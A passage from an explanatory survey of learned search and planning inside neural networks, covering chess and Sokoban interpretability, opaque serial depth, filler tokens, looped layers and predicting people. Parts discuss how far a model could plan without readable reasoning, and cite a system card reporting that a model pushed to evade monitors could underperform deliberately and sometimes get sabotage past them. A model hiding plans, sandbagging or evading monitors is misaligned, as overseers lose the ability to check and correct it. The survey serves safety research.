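The 32-layer network could run as many steps in sequence as the one with 15 passes, but it did not learn to use them much. The gain from look-ahead also depends on the task. In mazes, look-ahead raised accuracy only from 18.5% to 21.5%.

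### From small graphs to language models

Xu and colleagues repeated the star-graph test with language models, again without written reasoning. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could look five steps ahead after further training on a single depth. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026 that they could not train further, managed seven with examples in its prompt. Going from a model with 1.6 million weights to GPT-4o added only two steps, although the larger models could handle more branches.

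Learning a search method seems to be harder than running it. Models trained on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems beat chance on problems of up to eight steps. Models that learned to write out the route backwards from the goal solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

These limits may not hold for other tasks. A star graph is designed to give no sign of which branch is right, while a half-finished proof or program often shows whether it is on the right track. When such signs exist, training can reward partial progress, which might lead to a deeper search, but the network might instead learn to rely on the signs and never search. Ordinary text also mixes easy and hard problems, which should help a search to develop, but nobody has removed its shortcuts, as Saparov and colleagues did with their graphs.

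Graph problems give the network the goal and the links, or at least reveal the links as it explores. They can measure how hard it is for a network to learn to search, but not how likely it is to acquire an objective of its own.

Methods that work in small networks may not work in larger ones. Noci and colleagues added latent look-ahead to two existing language models, with half a billion and one billion weights. The results on mathematics and logic were mixed and overall no better than with ordinary training.

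## Look-ahead inside game-playing networks, and the price of replacing search

The graph experiments removed shortcuts on purpose, so a network had to search or guess. A network that learns to win at a game like chess has more choice, since it could work out what would follow from a move or rely on how the position looks. The most closely studied example is the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero.

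Leela normally pairs the network with a tree search that runs outside it. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, called the policy, and a forecast of the result, called the value. The search uses both to explore possible continuations, returning most often to moves with a high probability or good forecasts, then plays the move it has visited most. Leela's developers train the policy to match these visit counts, so that one forward pass predicts the result of the whole search. The network is therefore an amortized policy, but it may still do some search internally. To test this, researchers turn off the outside search, which would calculate future moves whether or not the network did.

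### Future moves inside a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the network with 15 layers and 109 million weights. This version has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without any outside search. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of about 64%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores about each square.

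The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move. They discarded those a weaker network could solve and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move without looking ahead, its information about h4 should matter no more than its information about most other squares.

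To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board and, partway through, replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from the altered board, a technique called activation patching. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's next piece would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched the 61 squares that were neither altered nor involved in these two moves. Patching the most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%.

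Two further experiments disabled parts of the attention mechanism. One of the network's 360 attention heads often carries information from the future square to the square of the immediate move. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing all the head's other 4,095 connections. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading its future square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

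Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, to predict where the player's next piece would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. The other experiments show that Leela uses this information, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show.

These results cover one line of play in unusually difficult positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines longer lines and alternatives. Counting each player's turn as one move, Cruz found effects from the fifth move in most types of puzzle and weak signs of the seventh. The network's limit seems to be near seven moves, far fewer than the 4,097 steps that Ma and Sojoudi's construction allows a 15-layer network on a graph.

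In 609 puzzles with an alternative line, damaging the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Switching between lines in this way is closer to search than following a single line. The mechanism also varied with the type of position, as the head Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less otherwise. Leela therefore seems to be between Wentworth's general problem-solver and Vendrov's collection of specialized rules.

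### When other habits override the look-ahead

A network can calculate the right move and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's network would choose if its remaining layers added nothing, and entered the resulting players in a tournament. The rating was 351 with no layers and 993 after six. It rose only to 1,082 after 11, then to 1,670 after 14 and 2,268 after all 15. The middle layers may contribute more than these ratings show, because later layers can use information that does not yet affect the chosen move.

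The researchers then found 8,648 difficult puzzles that the network solved at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. They call these forgotten puzzles. By the same criteria, the complete network solved 23,601. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87% involve a sacrifice and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68%, the network chose a quiet move instead. The network's value output rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases.

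The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments, the squares of future moves again had unusually large effects, and a probe could read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The difference came from the late layers, which increasingly favoured safe play. When the researchers shifted the internal numbers at one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

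That figure probably overstates how many answers the network had found and then suppressed. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let the network solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so part of its effect is to make the network play more aggressively. The network solved 519 additional puzzles in that set and failed 129 that it had solved before. Puzzles also reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do, so the caution that hurts the network on puzzles may be useful overall.

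When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have received the right answer, so a mistaken training objective does not explain the problem. The network seems to have learned a preference for safety from ordinary positions and applied it where it did not fit.

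Leela's look-ahead is therefore one of several influences on its move. Finding a search inside a network does not show that the search controls what the network does. An output that does not reflect the search also does not show that the search is absent or harmless, since a single adjustment here changed thousands of moves. With the outside search switched on, Leela also recovers forgotten puzzles, but it needs more search than it would with the policy from the second-to-last layer.

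### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Leela's policy learned from the results of a search, which may have made it more likely to look ahead. Networks that play Sokoban provide evidence without that complication because they learn by reinforcement learning alone. They receive 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box placed on a target, and lose 0.1 points for each step. Planning matters in Sokoban because a player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible.

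The network in these studies has only 1.29 million weights. It runs three layers three times before each step, for a serial depth of nine layers, and carries its internal state to the next step. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. When the probe outputs are drawn on the board, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from both ends at once, and several can grow in parallel.

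To check that the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the network's internal numbers to mark the short route as unused and point towards the long one. When they made these changes in the last layer, the network walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts.

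*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network plans better with extra time. Letting it run for six steps before it moved raised its success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 steps reduced the benefit slightly. Six steps add only 5% to the computation for a level that lasts the full 120 steps. In levels that the extra time makes solvable, the network tends to push the first box about four steps too early when it doesn't get that time.

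The network also learned to gain time to plan by walking in circles, and its plan changes 60% faster while it paces. Four steps of pacing lose 0.4 points of reward. Ignoring the points for individual boxes, they are worthwhile if they raise the chance of earning the 10-point bonus by more than four percentage points.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the network builds its plans. Its internal state consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square. They found that 59 of these channels store paths, mostly with one direction per channel, so a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Small tables of weights called kernels extend each path by a square or so at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. An obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along the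 path and erase its last few steps so another route can develop. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered the rate by 41.3%. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

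This kind of planning has a small overhead because the network applies the same kernels to every square and reuses them each time it runs, unlike a transformer, whose layers do not share weights. The routine can also work on larger boards. A network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers made its kernels 1.4 times stronger.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in their later study that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The evidence for an inner planner is strong, but whether it is an optimizer depends on how strictly one defines the term. In their earlier study, they concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and select the best. They later found competing routes, but the network does not score them by length. A shorter route usually wins because it connects to its target first. Like the inner learners of von Oswald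 and colleagues, the network also has no objective beyond its task.

### The exchange rate between training and search

Developers can also do the computation in advance by training a policy until it needs less search during play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then tested networks on the largest board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. For the same playing strength, ten times as much training reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15. At that rate, giving up a 512-position search entirely would take about 200 times as much training.

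Jones had expected improving play through search to take much less computation than improving it through training, because search only has to improve the decision at hand, while training has to improve decisions across every position that might arise. The better choice between more training and more search depends on how often the policy will be used. Suppose, with invented figures, that training a network takes as much computation as choosing a million moves with search. Ten times the training adds the equivalent of nine million moves, and each move afterwards takes a fifteenth of the computation. The extra training reduces total computation after about 9.6 million moves. Hex on a small board has simple rules and Jones's programs could play it almost perfectly, so the trade-off between training and search may differ elsewhere.

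The largest test in chess is described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used Stockfish, a leading search-based engine, to evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions. The 15.3 billion evaluations took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the evaluations. At about 30 legal moves per position and 50 milliseconds each, Stockfish takes 1.5 seconds to choose a move this way. The network would have to choose more than half a billion moves to save as much Stockfish time as the training data took, not counting the computation for training and running the network.

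The network earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. In their own tournament, the network scored 2299, while Stockfish scored 2711 with the time limit used for the training data and 2935 when it could divide 1.5 seconds among the moves. The network therefore gained much of the benefit of search, but remained about 400 points behind the version of Stockfish it learned from. When its top five moves all looked almost certain to win, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among them, because the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes searchless networks as playing at up to "master" strength, on the grounds that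 "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence.

Better network design reduced the computation per move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) gave its transformer a better way to represent how the squares of a chessboard relate. With 243 million weights, the network scored 2347 using 12.8 billion operations per move, while the network from Ruoss and colleagues scored 2299 using 427 billion. Part of the reduction comes from running the network once per position rather than once for every legal move.

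Monroe and Chalmers also measured the benefit of looking one move ahead, which means evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the best. This takes about 20 times as much computation. It raised AlphaZero's network from 1620 to 1853, but their own only from 2347 to 2385, because its stronger policy already captured most of the benefit of such a short search.

Deeper searches still help strong networks. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of adding search to a language model with 2.7 billion weights, trained only on text records of games. In external planning, ordinary code runs a tree search and calls the model for legal moves, resulting positions and evaluations. In internal planning, the model writes out a search tree as text and chooses a move in a single response.

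For internal planning, the researchers continued the model's training on written-out search trees with Stockfish's evaluations. The model then produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of nearly 6,000 test positions, and it played better when it wrote larger trees. In one example, its first choice was wrong, but it found the only winning move after exploring the three moves it rated highest one step further. Such a model searches in its chain of thought, using a procedure it learned from examples that the designers supplied.

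External planning improved play in all four games that Schultz and colleagues tested. With 100 search steps per move, the rating rose by 65 points in chess, 171 in Hex and 244 in Connect Four. In chess, going from 100 to 2,000 steps added another 221 points, or about 51 for each doubling.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a program that searches much further, to 100,000 steps per move, in less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The table shows its gain alongside the others. Each study used its own rating scale, so only the gains are roughly comparable across rows.

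| System | Rating without tree search | Rating with search | Search steps per move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, tested by Ruoss and colleagues | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 | 693 |
| Leela, tested by Ruoss and colleagues | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 | 566 |
| Language model of Schultz and colleagues | 2,923 | 3,209 | 2,000 | 286 |
| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 | 1,593 |

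The returns from more search diminish, and the final tenfold increase, in the last row, added only 137 points. A much smaller network trained to imitate that program's network reached 2,873 with the same 100,000 steps, so even a very large search did not make up for a weaker policy.

A larger network is another way to use more computation per move. Monroe and Chalmers's large network uses 60 times as many operations as their small one and scores 242 points higher, or about 41 points for each doubling of operations. Leela's 400-step search gains about 65 points for each doubling and needs no further training. The comparison is rough because the two networks also differed in length of training and number of training games.

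Strong chess programs combine both methods. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network with 191 million weights that plays without search and guides Leela's full search. Versions of Leela with this kind of network have finished ahead of Stockfish in several elite tournaments. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search.

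### When search is worth keeping

Most chess positions are new, so a policy has to do more than store answers. Schultz and colleagues found that only 10% of the positions in their model's test games had appeared in its training data, and almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 had. The model still played well, so it had learned patterns that carry over to new positions. These patterns fail in tactical positions, where moving one piece can change the best move completely. Jenner and colleagues selected such positions and found that the network looked ahead in them. The forgotten puzzles are also tactical, but the learned patterns determined the network's move in those, overriding look-ahead.

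A policy trained to imitate a search can be unprepared for its own games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* points out that the training games come from a player that searches, while a weaker policy without search reaches different positions. For example, it may often have to defend a position that a player that searches would have avoided. To address this, the paper has the policy play against itself without search and learn from the results.

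More serial depth does not automatically produce more search either. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a small network while keeping its total number of weights the same. It solved 79.5% of puzzles with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Leela's newer BT4 network has 15 layers, like its predecessor, but is wider. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, playing without search, won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

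Games favour search more than most tasks do. The rules determine the exact consequences of every move, the final result is unambiguous, and an opponent punishes mistakes that a rule of thumb would miss. A program can also generate as many training games as its developers have the computing power to run. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and Schultz and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to design a good value function for general conversation. A planner that has to guess the consequences of its actions makes errors that grow with each step, so it gains less from a long search. Mathematics and programming are closer to games, because a proof checker or a set of tests can check the result. Networks trained on those tasks are therefore more likely to benefit from an inner search than networks trained mainly to write ordinary prose.

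## How far language models plan without writing it down

A chess network does all its look-ahead in one forward pass, whereas a language model runs a new pass for every token it writes, and people can read the tokens. An agent inside the model that kept its plans out of the text would have to form them within the passes, so the amount of serial computation possible there limits how far ahead it could plan unseen.

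### How deep one pass is

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure of this limit. They break a model's calculation into simple operations on one or two numbers, mark the points where it produces readable text, and look for the longest chain of operations between two such points. A sum of 4,096 numbers adds only 12 operations to the chain, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

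For Google's open Gemma 3 models, they calculated a depth of at most 4,490 with 1 billion weights and 11,662 with 27 billion. So 27 times the weights gave only 2.6 times the depth. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width and S is the length of the text in tokens. With 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and about a million tokens, the depth is 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the width adds only 400, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years.

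Most of the thousands of operations are additions inside matrix multiplications, so they leave less room for a long plan than their number may suggest. On star graphs, the best language model that Xu and colleagues tested could look only seven steps ahead without writing the steps down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of a problem's size cannot solve every problem of choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. This result doesn't determine how long a plan any particular model can make, or limit a policy already stored in the weights.

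A model can't get around the limit by spreading a hidden calculation over several tokens. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the model keeps its internal results for earlier tokens, but when it processes a later token, only the layers above layer 40, for example, can read a result from layer 40. The calculation therefore moves upward until it runs out of layers, and only the chosen token goes back to the first layer.

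### Plans for a rhyme and for a line of code

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The first line was about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal numbers that tends to go with a particular concept. The second line normally ended with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit".

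Nainani and colleagues turned this kind of evidence into a test. A feature counts as a plan for a later word if it promotes that word and if weakening the feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the planned word, and makes the planned word disappear. If a feature matters only right before the word appears, the model counts as improvising.

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but no feature passed the test, so a rhyme is not evidence of a plan. Some features responded to sounds and others to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab", and the features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word.

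The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming tasks that it solved correctly. In one, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature for that "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. In other places the model improvised, and it could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next. The version without instruction tuning (training to follow requests) also planned, though less successfully, so instruction tuning seems to have refined the planning rather than created it.

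These plans are short, and a model can carry them out without comparing options or having any goal beyond the text. But the test would miss some kinds of plan. It looks for features that promote a particular word, so it can't detect a plan that no single word expresses, and the researchers excluded words that already appeared in the prompt. It also requires a plan to affect the next token, so it would miss an agent that was waiting for an opportunity if that agent wrote what it would have written anyway.

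*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that does not require researchers to name the planned word. The researchers trained a second network to compress parts of a model's internal state into short codes, then measured how much information the code for the state before an answer contains about the code for the later state. When a task required looking further ahead, the early state contained information about tokens beyond the next one, but when only local grammar mattered, the information was mostly about the next token.

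When several answers were correct, the model's state also kept some information about the ones it did not give. A search needs to keep alternatives available, but a model can do so without comparing them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat shared information as a direct measure of planning. A predictable text will produce some shared information even if the model does not prepare for what comes next. Their method also averages over many texts, so it can't show whether a model planned in a particular case.

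A probe also detects only the property that researchers trained it to detect. If none of these methods detects a plan, that is only weak evidence that no plan exists.

### Answering at once

Researchers can test how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, even if they don't know how it stores its plans, by making it answer immediately and recording which problems it still solves. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, measured this ability as the time humans need for maths problems that the model solves half the time. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, estimated the human times, so they are rough.

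According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT)*, Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy maths problems when it had to answer immediately. Adding meaningless text such as "1 2 3" before the answer raised this to 51%. Earlier studies found that models released before 2024 gained nothing from such filler tokens.

Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel but almost no more in sequence. The model can work on a separate part of a calculation at each filler token, much as the parallel warehouse program tests many loads at once. But the filler text is fixed in advance, so it can't carry a result back to the bottom layer.

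*Reading Between the Dots* examines how two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, use filler tokens in tasks that involve retrieving facts, combining numbers in parallel and manipulating strings. When the researchers moved the internal results stored at the filler tokens from one problem to another, the answers moved with them. The researchers could follow this work inside the network, though none of it appeared in the visible text.

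Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that better pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) has made models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". Pachocki gave this as one reason why OpenAI can rely less on reading its models' reasoning. Greater depth probably explains only part of the improvement, because Pachocki also said that the depth of OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The newer models may store more knowledge or make better use of each layer.

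OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning text, which suggested that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This limit would be expected if the model still has to write out long plans.

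### Search in written reasoning

Each token of written reasoning starts another pass through all the model's layers, so a 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens runs 100,000 layers in sequence. To run that many in a single pass, the model would need 1,000 times as many layers. Written reasoning also lets a model try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. Sheffield and colleagues observe that developers have increased serial computation by using written reasoning instead of making networks much deeper.

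The disadvantage is that a token carries very little information. A choice among 131,072 tokens carries at most 17 bits, while an internal state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. Wang and colleagues point out that a model must therefore either describe its intermediate results in tokens or work them out again.

If training rewards correct answers and allows long reasoning, a model has little need to fit a deep search into one forward pass, so the search is more likely to develop in its written reasoning. An agent that searches in its text can also take far more serial steps than one that hides its search, but it risks discovery.

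### Layers that repeat

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, which adds depth without adding weights. Like written reasoning, looping lets a network reuse a routine it learned once.

*Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on when running the same layers more than once helps. One study compared a block of 12 layers, run twice, with a network of 24 separate layers, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped network averaged 34.3 on maths word problems, against 29.3 for the unlooped one, but it was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40. Both networks ran 24 layers per token, so looping reduced the number of weights but not the arithmetic.

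Training a network with many loops also takes a lot of memory and computation, because the error signal must travel back through every loop. Training for Huginn, a looped model, sent the signal back through only the last eight loops. Some looped models can stop early on easy inputs, but Le and colleagues found that running fewer loops does not always make a model faster in practice.

Looped layers appear to have reached the largest commercial models in 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI used looped layers in part of Astra, and that the technique can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the method. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*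 argues that OpenAI probably limited the number of loops to keep Astra's depth close to that of existing models. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. They estimate that even a doubling would equal years of growth in depth at the usual rate.

Kimi K3, an open model from China, uses Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a running state from token to token. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3 has much more depth per layer than standard transformers, which they find somewhat concerning.

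After each token, the full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues feeds its top-layer state back to the bottom together with the token. This adds less than 1% to the arithmetic of generating text. Versions with 1 billion weights matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and they often wrote shorter reasoning.

Training is harder because each state depends on the one before. Wang and colleagues approximate this dependence by running the whole text through the network more than once. In one schedule, 75% of training used a single pass, 22% used two and 3% used three. That is roughly 28% more passes than ordinary training, which is less than the extra text would have required. But nobody has reported such a model at the scale of the leading systems.

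The table uses the rules of Sheffield and colleagues to compare these designs, starting from a hypothetical network with a depth of 10,000 per pass.

| Design | Longest calculation without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with written reasoning | 10,000 |
| All layers run four times per token | 40,000 |
| Internal state fed back over 1,000 tokens | 10 million |
| Unreadable memory that the model can keep rewriting | no fixed limit |

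The results depend on what counts as readable. Text-diffusion models write many tokens at once and then revise them repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that one such model has up to 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't interpret its intermediate steps, but only 1.1 times if they can. For ordinary transformers, Sheffield and colleagues count written reasoning as readable even if later training garbles it, because they want developers to be able to calculate the depth before training. A low figure therefore means that a long plan has to pass through the text, though people may not be able to understand it.

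## What it costs to predict a person or another agent

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so it matters how much of a person a network has to compute to predict one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to copy someone's behaviour. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of the behaviour at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. "Prediction" is a less confusing word for the second, because a simulated agent may well have goals of its own.

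Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none.

### Computing a brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways to estimate the answer. One counts the operations needed to model what neurons and synapses do. Another scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, that anything from 10¹³ to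 10¹⁷ is plausible, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These figures assume the right software and apply to matching human-level performance, not reproducing a particular person.

Recent work has hardly changed the central estimate. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. It adds, however, that including the processing in neurons' branches and the brain's slower chemical signals would raise the estimate by orders of magnitude.

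Estimates for a detailed emulation vary far more widely. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues still call the requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which biological details matter. They estimate that emulating a human brain with either of two fairly simple neuron models would take a computing cluster about as large as those that train leading AI models, and neither emulation could form new memories.

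Researchers have already run networks of this size. In 2024, Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion connections on a Chinese supercomputer, at 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. That rate is only about 1% of the processors' peak, since much of the work consists of moving small pieces of data around. It measures how fast the machine ran, not how much computation there is in a second of brain activity.

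Feng and colleagues' network is the size of a brain but does not reproduce any particular person's. Brain scans determine roughly which regions connect, and the program chooses the strength of each connection at random. To emulate a particular person, researchers would have to measure the connections in that person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that scanning one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel, and that a wiring diagram alone would still not determine how each neuron behaves.

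### Computing a prediction

The earlier estimate of two operations per weight for each token leaves out the work of looking back at earlier text, as *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) includes it:

operations per token = 2N + 4 × layers × attention width × L,

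where N is the number of active weights, L is the number of tokens so far, and the attention width is the number of heads times the size of each. With 70 billion weights, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this comes to 1.4 × 10¹¹ + 2.6 million × L. A text of 1,000 tokens adds only about 2%.

The table converts each brain estimate into tokens from a model of this size, ignoring the look-back term.

| Operations per second of brain activity | Source of the figure | Tokens for the same computation |
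|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 71 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central estimate | 7,100 |
| 10¹⁷ | high end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 710,000 |
| 10³⁰ | high end of the 2008 range for emulation | 7 × 10¹⁸ |

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a system that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. According to heise online's news report *Study*, Centaur was built from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. The researchers trained it further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, all described in ordinary language. It predicted the choices of participants it had not been trained on better than existing cognitive models did.

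Suppose the description of an experiment is 1,000 tokens long. Centaur needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to read it and predict a choice. A participant might take three minutes to read the same text. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the participant's brain would perform 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations in that time, more than a thousand times as many as Centaur. Even at 10¹³ operations per second, it would perform about 13 times as many. This comparison leaves out training. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that took about a billion times as much computation to train as to classify one image.

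Critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and the same method could fit data from any other domain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching outputs cannot show whether a system thinks. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it also supports the view that good prediction does not require a copy of the thing predicted, which bears on the question of overhead.

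### How close the predictions come

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to predict individuals' survey answers. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances, and repeated it two weeks later. A language model then predicted each person's answers from information about them.

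People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers used the participants' consistency as a benchmark. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracies. The final column includes only the improvement over predicting the most common answer for everyone.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
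| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks earlier | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

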